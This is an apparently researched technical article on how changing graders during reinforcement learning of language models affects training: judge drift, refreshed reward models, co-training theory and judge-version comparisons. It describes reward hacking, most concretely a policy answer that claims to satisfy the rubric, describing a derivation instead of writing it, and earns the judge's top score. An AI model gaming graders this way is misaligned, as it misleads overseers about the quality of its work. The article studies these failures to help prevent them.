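# Changing the grader during reinforcement learning: judge drift, refreshed reward models and co-training

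## How a grader's scores train a model, and how the grader can change

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an answer key or a set of tests. Health advice and scientific explanations have no such key, so developers use a second model to score them. The model in training is called the policy, the scoring model is the grader, and the grader's score is the reward.

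Some graders are reward models, which learn from labelled examples, usually pairs of answers with one marked as better, and output a number. Others are judges, which are general-purpose language models that read an answer together with instructions, often a rubric (a written list of criteria). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to calculate a reward from a rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge returns yes or no on each criterion, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A criterion that describes a fault counts as met when the answer avoids the fault. An answer that meets criteria worth 6 points out of 10 scores 0.6.

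### From scores to training

A common algorithm for turning scores into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematical model, introduced. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of answers from the policy, 64 of them in that paper, and converts each answer's score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

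Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3.

Adding 0.1 to all four scores, or halving them all, leaves the advantages the same. So a new judge that is harsher by a constant amount lowers the average score on the engineers' charts but does not change the training signal. A new judge affects GRPO training only where it changes the order of the answers within a group or the relative gaps between their scores.

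Small changes can matter a lot, though, when the answers' scores are close together. If three answers score 0.70 and the fourth scores 0.71, the fourth gets an advantage of about 1.7, more than the clear winner got in the example above. A judge update that moves one score by 0.01 could give that advantage to a different answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this bias toward prompts whose scores vary little and mentions a proposal to drop the division. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

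Most versions of the algorithm also hold the policy near its starting point. They maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take outputs that the policy produces, divide the policy's probability for each by the reference's probability, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference would rarely write. The penalty is there because a grader is least reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Not everyone keeps the penalty: *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker, omits it.

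### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the grader's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *OPD Before RL*. They trained models on science questions using a judge and a rubric, and one task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. After 600 training steps, one model's answer included a description of a derivation instead of the derivation. It stated that the combinatorial count came first, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, that every section had a clear label, and that the response met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer the maximum score of 1.000 and gave 0.648 to another model's answer that wrote out actual equations.

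Wang and colleagues then instructed the same judge to give no credit for such claims and had it regrade the suspect answers. This instruction lowered the first model's average score across the test questions from 0.830 to 0.404, though the judge's weights and the answers were unchanged.

A small piece of notation from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, helps here. They write a judge's score as a sum:

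score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything the judge rewards other than true quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Hacking is a stretch of training in which the average bias term rises while true quality stalls or falls. (Some papers, including *RubricArmor* (2026), use the word only when true quality falls.) In these terms, changing the grader replaces one bias term with another. The appeal is that answers that scored well because of the old bias lose their advantage, but the policy will then train against the new grader's bias.

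### Ways the reward can move

A moving reward, known technically as a non-stationary reward, can give the same answer a different score later in training. This requires a change to the grader's weights or, if the grader is a judge, to its rubric or other instructions.

The crudest way to change the grader is to replace the judge, either because its supplier releases a new version or because the training team decides to pay for a stronger one. The timing does not depend on the policy. Judge drift is the resulting change in the scores of identical outputs, and researchers can measure it without a training run by giving both judges the same texts. On the same medical answers and rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the cheap judge GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. Switching from one to the other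 would therefore change at least 9% of the yes-or-no verdicts.

Developers refresh a reward model because the policy has changed. *DeepSeekMath* describes a procedure for doing this, on the grounds that the old reward model "may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy". After the policy trains for a while, the developers sample its outputs, use them to build new training data for the reward model, and continue the reward model's training on that data with 10% of older data mixed in. The policy then resumes training against the updated reward model. The reward model doesn't change between refreshes, so the policy faces a series of fixed targets. The procedure also resets the reference copy in the KL penalty to the current policy at the start of each round, so after the first round the penalty no longer measures distance from the original model.

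Co-training removes the pauses and updates the grader and policy within the same run. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the grader learns to distinguish the policy's answers from a teacher model's, and its output is the reward. If the grader trains only on the policy's latest answers, what it has to learn changes after every policy update. Failures that the policy has stopped producing also drop out of the grader's training data, even when the policy could still produce them. To prevent this, the paper keeps a pool of older comparisons in the training data, similar to the 10% of older data in *DeepSeekMath*.

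The rubric can also change while the judge stays the same. *CARE* (2026) treats this as the counterpart of refreshing a reward model. A criterion with a loophole can be rewritten, and a new criterion can be added if none covers a new trick. This is cheaper than collecting fresh human labels, which a refresh usually requires. A rubric can also change independently of the policy's behaviour. *RubricArmor* describes Rubric Dropout, which removes a random subset of the criteria at every step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice.

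A grader can also become stale without changing. Its weights and rubric are the same as at the start of training, and it would give any old answer the same score as before, but it is less accurate on the different answers the policy now writes. Some papers call this judge drift too. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human evaluation when the stream of cases changes, and they state that the judge itself need not change.

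An experiment by Kleinkop and colleagues gives some sense of how abruptly a judge can lose accuracy, although it involved no policy training. They gave a judge 500 turns of customer-service conversation, periodically retuned its prompt on human ratings, and changed the mix of ratings after turn 214. With one tuning method, the judge's typical error on a five-point scale rose from 0.38 just before the shift to 0.67 just after it, slightly worse than with an untuned prompt. Later retuning reduced the error to 0.48. At the shift, all twelve combinations of judge and tuning method they tested lost some of their lead over the untuned prompt. Fitting a grader closely to recent outputs may make it less accurate when the outputs change again, though the researchers stop short of claiming that this overfitting was the cause.

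A team can tell a changed grader from a stale one by periodically rescoring a fixed collection of outputs, called an anchor set, and checking how well the grader agrees with people on new outputs. If the anchor scores shift by more than ordinary noise, the grader or its instructions have changed. If the anchor scores hold steady while agreement with people declines, the grader has gone stale, which rescoring old outputs alone would not reveal.

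### The problem in 2017

Both problems appear in an early paper on learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the true score. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to assign each clip a total reward R so that

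probability that people prefer clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

fitted the choices people made. The agent trained on the predicted reward, its new behaviour supplied new clips, and the new comparisons went back into the predictor, all at the same time. This was co-training.

Christiano and colleagues chose their learning algorithms partly because the learned reward "may be non-stationary", meaning that it may change during training. They used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards higher-scoring behaviour and had already worked on problems with a changing reward. (GRPO is a later method of this kind.) For the robots, they also adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour, because their algorithm limited the size of each update and the agent might otherwise explore too little as the reward changed.

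Christiano and colleagues then tested a predictor that learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, and it did poorly. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover. The predictor captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part could produce what the paper calls "bizarre behavior". In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, not just once at the start.

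The experiments used games and simple robots, with three to five runs per condition and simulated labels derived from the true score, so the result may not transfer to language models. The failure could be observed directly because the true score was available, which is rarely the case with open-ended text. The paper also gives weak evidence that a changing reward can make training less stable. On the robot tasks, training on a learned reward tended to be less stable than training on the true one, though average performance was comparable. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the changes, because the learned reward was also imperfect.

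### Two expectations

There is a good argument that a policy will learn to exploit a fixed grader. A developer writes the rubric or trains the reward model before seeing how the policy behaves in training, and Mahmoud and colleagues point to work arguing that rubrics written in advance can miss behaviour that emerges only during training. *RubricArmor* restates an older finding that, past a certain point, further optimization against a reward model lowers the gold reward, which is the score from a stronger grader treated as the ground truth. If exploitation is the main danger, keeping the grader fixed is riskier than changing it.

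There is also a good argument that a policy may never converge if its reward keeps changing. Ordinary gradient methods assume a fixed objective. *RRC* (2026) argues that a reward that shifts with the policy violates this assumption, making the gradient noisier and training less stable. It recommends comparing answers with a set drawn from a fixed reference policy. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cooperating agents whose reward weights changed every episode "chase a moving objective rather than converging on any single one". This failure came partly from a separate network that predicts future reward and could not keep up with the changes. GRPO has no such network, but the rest of the argument also applies to language models. Behaviour that earns credit under one version of the reward can be penalised under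 the next, and the policy then spends its training unlearning it.

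## What theory predicts when the policy and the grader adapt to each other

A policy can fail to converge even when the grader responds sensibly to every change in the policy's behaviour. The simplest example involves only two numbers.

### Two players that circle each other

Let y be the length of the policy's answers relative to the ideal length, so that y = 0 is ideal and a negative y means the answers are too short. Let x be the amount by which the grader rewards extra length, with a negative x meaning a penalty. The policy changes y to raise the product xy, and the grader changes x to lower it. If both move at the same time, in gradient steps of size 0.1, then

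new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the answers have the ideal length and the grader ignores length. If training starts from x = 1 and y = 0, the answers get longer because the grader rewards length. The reward for length then shrinks and turns into a penalty, the answers get shorter until they are too short, and the grader starts to reward length again. The full cycle takes about 63 steps.

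The loops also get wider. Squaring the two new values and adding them gives 1.01 × (x² + y²), so the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps, the distance itself is about 1.64 times what it was. Steps of 0.01 would slow the growth in squared distance to 0.01% a step but not stop it. If the players take turns, so that the policy reacts to the grader's newest x, they keep circling in loops that no longer widen.

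Now add a pull of strength 0.1 towards the equilibrium on both players:

new x = x − 0.1 × (y + 0.1x)

new y = y + 0.1 × (x − 0.1y)

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the spiral shrinks. After 100 steps, the distance is about 0.61 times its starting value.

The KL penalty is the closest equivalent to this pull for the policy. For the grader, it is weight decay, which shrinks the grader's weights towards zero, or keeping older examples in its training data. None of these pulls towards the equilibrium, because nobody knows where that is. The KL penalty pulls towards the reference model, whose answers may have the wrong length. If they are too long by 1, the spiral ends near x = −0.10 and y = 0.01, with answers slightly too long and a grader that permanently penalises length. This bias is small, but a stronger pull would increase it.

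Different update speeds, which theorists call a separation of timescales, can also stop the circling. Suppose the pull stays, the grader adapts fully before each policy step, and the policy's step is shortened to 0.01. The grader's best reply to any y is x = −10y, so each policy step multiplies the length error y by about 0.90, without overshooting. The grader now always responds to the current answers, whereas in the spiral it was still responding to earlier ones.

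The game is a poor model of most graders because its grader gains exactly what the policy loses. With a reward model fitted to human labels, a high score for an answer people like both lowers the reward model's error and raises the policy's reward. The spiral is more relevant to adversarial co-training, such as the set-up in *Persistent Negatives*, where the grader learns to tell the policy's answers from a teacher's. Even that grader has to keep scoring the teacher's answers highly, a constraint the x player doesn't have.

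### When repeated retraining settles

The theory of models that change the data they later learn from is a better starting point for a grader that learns from labels. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the resulting defaults, the new model changes the interest rates again. The theory describes repeated refreshes of a grader if the grader takes the place of the bank's model and the answers a policy writes after training against it take the place of the loan outcomes.

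Their condition for retraining to settle involves three quantities. Sensitivity is how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Strong convexity is a lower limit on how sharply the model's training loss curves upward, like the steepness of a bowl measured in its flattest direction. Smoothness is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

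sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

A stable model is one that retraining on its own consequences would leave unchanged. The proof shows that each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most

contraction factor = sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity

The table shows how a starting distance of 1 would change with factors of 0.5 and 1.2 if every round reached the limit.

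| Round | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.49 |

When the factor is above 1, retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle, though a particular system still may. Perdomo and colleagues show that each of the theorem's assumptions is necessary by constructing a case where retraining fails without it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) finds the same threshold when the model takes single gradient steps instead of training to completion.

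In one of the failures, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at least one half, the outcome is 0, and otherwise the outcome is 1. Retraining the model on these outcomes makes its output alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A grader could do much the same. It might penalise a trick until the trick vanished from the policy's answers, then retrain on answers without the trick and stop penalising it, which would let the trick return.

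This suggests keeping some data that the policy cannot influence. Lee and Zrnic (2026) prove in *Partially Performative Prediction* that if a share α of the training data comes from outside the loop, the contraction factor falls to (1 − α) times its old value. A factor of 1.2 becomes 1.08 with 10% outside data and 0.6 with 50%, and it drops below 1 once the outside share exceeds one sixth. If the 10% of older data in the *DeepSeekMath* refresh counted as outside data, it would help only a system that was already close to settling. The outside data can drift too, for example when the labelling guidelines change. The stable point then moves, and Lee and Zrnic show that the loss from tracking it grows with the total distance it moves.

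### Stable but not good

A stable point can be worse than an unstable one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. To put numbers on a simplified version, suppose that forecasting heads with probability 0.5 + θ makes the actual probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. Someone who starts with θ = 0 sees 70% heads and forecasts 0.7. This raises the share of heads to 74%, the next forecast raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where forecast and frequency agree. The average squared error there is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 produces heads 76.7% of the time and has a lower error, 0.1833. It overstates the chance of heads, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than offsets the overstatement.

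Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the lowest-error model are close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is strongly convex. For a grader, however, low error only means that it accurately scores the answers the policy writes. Those answers can still be poor, whether the grader is the stable one or the one with the lowest error. A grader could even reduce its error by pushing the policy towards answers that are easy to grade, just as the 0.833 forecast makes the coin easier to predict.

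In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mandal and colleagues studied the case where the policy is the model that retrains, and both its rewards and the way its environment responds to actions depend on which policy is in use. Repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if the rewards and the environment change smoothly with the policy's behaviour and the training objective includes a regularisation term, which serves a similar purpose to the pull in the xy game. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends this to environments that also depend on their own previous state. That is closer to a refreshed reward model, which continues from its old weights. But *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that all the earlier methods aim for a stable policy that is suboptimal, because each round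 of retraining treats the current environment as fixed.

Strong convexity is the least realistic of these assumptions for language models, because the loss of a neural network has many valleys and flat directions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails. Two approaches partly avoid this problem. The first is to train only the final linear layer of the reward model, with a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex. The second is to change the assumption about how the data respond, which lets *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) prove convergence for losses that are not convex in the parameters.

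Sensitivity probably matters more, and it depends heavily on how hard the policy trains. If training reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, each answer's probability would be proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). With β = 0.04, raising one answer's score by 0.1 would multiply its odds against any other answer by about 12. With β = 0.4, the odds would rise by only 28%. Without the penalty, the optimum is the highest-scoring answer, and a tiny change in the grader can replace it with a very different one. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, which also limits sensitivity. The theory therefore supports a stronger KL penalty and less policy training between refreshes, but it doesn't determine how much of either is enough for a given model. Its finite-sample guarantee doesn't settle this either, because the number of samples it requires grows exponentially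 with the dimension of the data.

### The policy as leader

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) addresses what the policy gains by changing its own grader, which none of the results above describes. Iterative RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the reward model is refreshed.

They treat the procedure as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower then makes its best reply. The policy, with weights θ, leads by producing answers. The reward model, with weights φ, follows by fitting itself to labels on those answers. This gives a two-level problem:

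maximise J(θ, φ\*(θ)) over θ

where φ\*(θ) is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

J is the policy's usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. L is the reward model's average error on the policy's answers, plus a regularisation term. The policy's weights enter J twice, once because they determine which answers the current reward model scores, and again because those answers determine the next reward model. The gradient therefore has two parts:

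∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ\*/dθ)

The left-hand part is the ordinary policy gradient. The right-hand part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, multiplies the effect of the reward model's weights on the average score by the effect of the policy's weights on the reward model. Ordinary iterated training leaves this term out because each round of policy training treats the reward model as fixed. This applies to GRPO as well as to the older algorithms that the paper names.

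The steering term works like an addition to each answer's reward. If the reward model learns by reducing its squared error, the addition is

−(score − true quality) × overlap

where the overlap measures how much training on this answer would change the scores of the policy's answers in general. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer. Retraining on that answer will lower its score, and a positive overlap means that the policy's other scores will fall too. The addition is then negative, so the answer is less attractive than its current score suggests. An underrated answer gets a bonus.

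Gauthier and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on the full gradient would be "naturally self-correcting". That depends on the overlap being positive. If correcting one overrated answer would raise the policy's scores elsewhere, the same formula rewards the policy for producing that answer. Self-correction also depends on accurate labels, because "true quality" in the formula is in practice whatever the labels measure. If labellers prefer flattery, retraining on flattering answers raises the scores of those answers, and the steering term encourages more flattery.

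When training omits the term, Gauthier and colleagues expect what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates and retraining on those answers makes the problem worse. In their main argument, retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. In an appendix, retraining may well correct those errors instead, but by then the policy has moved on to others. An anchor set could distinguish these two accounts. If retraining reinforces errors, old exploits would keep their high scores after a refresh, whereas if the policy is moving from one error to the next, their scores would fall while new exploits appeared.

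The choice of leader depends on how fast each model updates. Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader, on the grounds that their reward model trains nearly to completion between policy updates. They note that Chakraborty and colleagues make the reward model the leader, which seems a better fit when the policy trains for a long time between brief refreshes of the reward model. When both models take small steps in the same run, neither makes a best reply to the other, and the behaviour may be closer to the xy game.

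### The proposed correction and its tests

Foresighted policy optimisation restores the missing term. Computing it exactly would require inverting a matrix with a row for every weight in the reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation. They replace the overlap with the squared size of the gradient of the answer's own score. This is never negative, so an overrated answer can no longer receive a bonus. Suppose answer A scores 8 but should score 5, answer B correctly scores 7, the squared gradient is 1 for both, and the correction has strength 0.5. A's adjusted score is 8 − 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 6.5, which is below B's unchanged score of 7.

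This "relaxed" correction needs the true quality of every answer, which training teams don't have. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the correction lowers the score further. For reward models trained on pairs, the same correction applies to the gap between two answers' scores.

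In the first test, an "answer" was a list of 50 numbers rather than text. Only three of the numbers affected true quality, which peaked when all three equalled 2. The reward model could only compute a weighted sum, so it couldn't represent a peak. Over 300 rounds of ordinary iterated training, the policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true quality fell. With the relaxed correction, the policy ended close to the peak.

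For an idealised version of this set-up, Gauthier and colleagues prove that ordinary training converges to a bad solution. The policy always gives its best response to the current reward model, which is an answer pointing in the same direction as the reward model's weights. Training on that answer changes the length of the weights but not their direction, so the policy never produces evidence about any other direction for the reward model to learn from. Training converges smoothly, so the scores would look normal to a team watching them, but the final answer overshoots even the best point along its initial direction. This also limits the benefit of separated update speeds, because the policy here adapts fully while the reward model takes small steps, and the result is still wrong.

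The second test used a small neural network as the reward model, lists of ten numbers as answers, and 4,000 rounds. Ordinary training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. This pattern held across five random seeds. Two simpler changes also worked without the correction. Enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 units each to 256 largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all past training data brought ordinary training close to the best answer. Enlarging the store of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Collapse in this experiment seems to require both a missing gradient term and a reward model that is too small or loses what it learned from earlier data.

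The same experiment tested the derivation's assumption of strong convexity. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature of the reward model's loss at 81 points during training and found a direction of downward curvature at every one. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed with the full matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions). This is reassuring about the approximation, but the full formula itself is not justified at these points, because the reward model was not at a unique best reply.

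In the third test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens, and training made the selected answer more likely. The reward model was a separate, smaller network, and only its last layer was trained. They then compared the trained models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge.

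| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is hard to interpret. The relaxed correction selected answers using the same source of preferences that supplied the reward model's labels, and ordinary training had no such access. Its advantage may therefore come from better information and have little to do with steering. The preferences were also artificial. They came from a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which favoured text to which it assigned high probability, so "true quality" meant resemblance to what the model tended to write before training. The judge was also told to penalise confident falsehoods, which favours evasive answers.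 When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the ordinary model correctly answered that none do, while the relaxed model said it couldn't provide information.

The lookahead comparison is fairer because that correction did not consult the preference source when selecting answers, but its result is much weaker. The lookahead model won 30% of the questions, lost 25% and tied on the rest. The one-sided p-value of 0.029 reflects variation between questions but not between training runs, and there was only one run of each kind. The comparisons also leave out the model before training, so they don't show that ordinary training collapsed. The experiment took about ten hours on a laptop and is at best weak evidence that the correction helps. The strongest evidence for collapse comes from the toy problems, where true quality was known.

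### Old scores under a new reward

The theory so far assumes that every update uses the current grader's scores, but some learning algorithms store old scores and keep training on them. If a stored answer got 0.8 from the old grader and would get 0.3 from the new one, a learner trained on both labels equally often estimates 0.55, which neither grader would give. In algorithms with a value network, which predicts future reward, the predictions also reflect the old reward until the network has retrained. Until then, policy updates treat the difference between the predictions and the new rewards as a change in how well the policy is behaving.

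*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports how severe this can be. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. A language model translated an operator's instruction into five weights, for things such as speed and collision avoidance, which determined a small bonus added to the agents' reward. The learning algorithm kept the last 5,000 episodes in memory, each with the reward calculated at the time. In one condition the language model set new weights after every episode, so the memory mixed rewards from thousands of different weightings.

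Without the bonus, the agents succeeded in 74.4% of episodes. With weights that changed every episode, success fell to 15.2%, and all five random seeds ended between 11.7% and 18.0%. The bonus was only about 5% of the size of the main reward, so its size does not by itself explain the drop. Slowing the changes raised success above the no-bonus level, to 86.7% when the weights moved only a fifth of the way towards each new target and 84.1% when they were frozen for long phases.

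The result does not hold across the paper's own tasks. In a foraging task that the agents almost never solved unaided, constantly changing weights still raised success from 0.1% to 95.0%. In a simple StarCraft battle that the agents already won 98.8% of the time, the win rate fell only to 96.4%. The paper suggests that changing rewards are most dangerous when a policy is already competent but still improving, and it acknowledges that one task per category can't establish this. Stale stored rewards also can't account for the full collapse on their own. They were present when a simpler learning algorithm used the same memory, yet performance on the landmark task fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%.

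GRPO avoids most of this because it has no value network and trains on new answers that the current grader has just scored. Earlier work cited in the paper also shows that a changing bonus of this kind does no harm in cooperative tasks when agents learn only from fresh experience. The problem can return if a training system reuses scores to save time or if the grader changes while a group is only partly scored. Suppose a group has four equally good answers. The old judge gives two of them 0.6, and a new judge that is harsher by 0.1 gives the other two 0.5. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training favours two answers only because of when they were scored. The constant difference between the judges doesn't cancel out because the group contains scores from both. Keeping the answers and rescoring them whenever the grader changes fixes this.

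## Scoring the same outputs with old and new judge versions

When the old and new judges score the same texts, any difference beyond the noise of repeated scoring must come from the change of judge. Real upgrades don't change all scores evenly, so adjusting for them is harder than subtracting a constant.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used old and new versions of judge models to score the same 348 research proposals. The proposals were derived from machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had scored for soundness. The main judges were three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Because anyone can download these models, the researchers could fix the exact weights of each version, which a customer of a hosted model can't do.

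Zhang and Yang tested the assumption that newer judges are stricter. They preregistered their prompts, measures and analysis code before each of the study's six stages, so they could not pick a convenient analysis after seeing the scores. They later made 17 amendments, most of which added tests, and they report documenting each one before seeing the results it affected.

### Three upgrades

Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed a pool that the researchers sampled without regard to defects. The pool figures below for Qwen and Gemma come from 220 of those 300. SD is the standard deviation of the scores.

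| Upgrade | Average change on the pool | Separation of clean and flawed anchors | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 SD | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 SD | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 SD | 59% |

Qwen is the simplest case. The new version was more lenient on both the anchors and the pool, by about the same amount (0.31 SD on the anchors), and it separated clean proposals from flawed ones better than the old version did.

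Gemma's average shift was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was stricter by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 SD on the middle third and 0.43 SD on the top third. Much of this reordering looks like an improvement, since the new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

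Mistral's new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It had evidently used the content of the proposals, because its written justifications were specific to each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its counts distinguished clean from flawed anchors better than the old version's did. It failed at converting its assessments into scores. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised the spread of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.94 for the old version. After the same upgrade, scores didn't cluster this way on a set of 48 code-review tasks, where the most common score accounted for only 31% of the results. A team that tests a new judge on one kind of text, or with one wording of the prompt, can't assume the result will hold for another.

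The turnover figures in the table need more care than the averages, since a judge that samples its answers gives somewhat different scores each time. Zhang and Yang therefore had every judge score the pool again. Between two passes by the same version, the top 30% changed by 24% and 29% for the two Qwen models, 24% and 11% for the Gemmas, and 38% and 3% for the Mistrals. They attribute 12 percentage points of Qwen's turnover to the upgrade, 35 of Gemma's and 14 of Mistral's. Those numbers imply total turnover of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which fits the table for Qwen but not for the other two. With Mistral the likely culprit is ties. If 93% of proposals share a score, membership of the top 30% depends almost entirely on the rule for breaking ties, so the 59% is a poor measure of how far the judge's opinions moved. (Two random selections would differ by 70%.)

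Rank correlation is a safer guide. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. For Qwen, τ was 0.61 between versions and at least 0.68 between repeat passes by the same version. The corresponding figures were 0.51 and at least 0.70 for Gemma, and 0.19 and at least 0.34 for Mistral. All three upgrades therefore changed the order of the proposals more than noise alone would, although the margin is small for Qwen.

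### Do the versions just know different things?

A newer model might score differently because it has more knowledge of the subject. If so, giving both versions the same information should narrow the gap between their scores. Zhang and Yang tested this on Qwen and Gemma with short packets of neutral facts that another model had extracted from each proposal. The packets narrowed the gap by 0.06 SD, an estimate consistent with zero, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. Packets of general background with no information about the proposal narrowed it by 0.17 SD for Qwen and 0.11 SD for Gemma. Any small effect of the fact packets therefore probably came from the change in prompt format.

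This doesn't fully rule out a knowledge gap. By design, the fact packets touched on only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had verified, so they left out most of what a good judge would need to know. Lists of actual defects covered 29% and narrowed Qwen's gap, but they did little for Gemma's, and a preregistered replication on Mistral failed.

A control condition in the same experiment is more relevant to reward hacking. Zhang and Yang attached lists of other proposals' defects to clean proposals. These irrelevant lists lowered the old Qwen's scores by 0.95 points and the new Qwen's by only 0.30, so the upgrade made the judge harder to sway with authoritative text. The lists lowered scores by 0.27 points for both Gemma versions. If a policy had learned to exploit this deference, the Qwen upgrade would have removed most of the benefit and the Gemma upgrade none of it.

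### Newer judges are not reliably stricter or more accurate

The direction of the shift seems unpredictable. Zhang and Yang also tested two dated versions of a hosted model, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and here the newer one was stricter, by 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on 220 proposals from the pool. Switching to GPT-5.5 changed 27% of the proposals in the top 30%, compared with 18% when GPT-5.5 scored the pool twice. When they replaced DeepSeek's cheaper flash model with its pro model, scoring became more lenient by 0.42 SD.

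*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), another preregistered study, found the same inconsistency within a single product line. Twelve judges graded 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised the average score by 45 points, but upgrading from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133, so extrapolating from the first upgrade would have given the wrong direction for the second. Three other upgrades changed the average by −19, +125 and −71 points.

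Prompt changes can have larger effects than these. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, the average score of the same eight saved outputs went from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10 across three versions of a ChatGPT-based judge. Eight outputs is a very small sample, but sampling can't easily explain a jump from the bottom of the scale to the top. The paper treats the judge's prompt as part of the measuring instrument and recommends never pooling scores from different judge versions.

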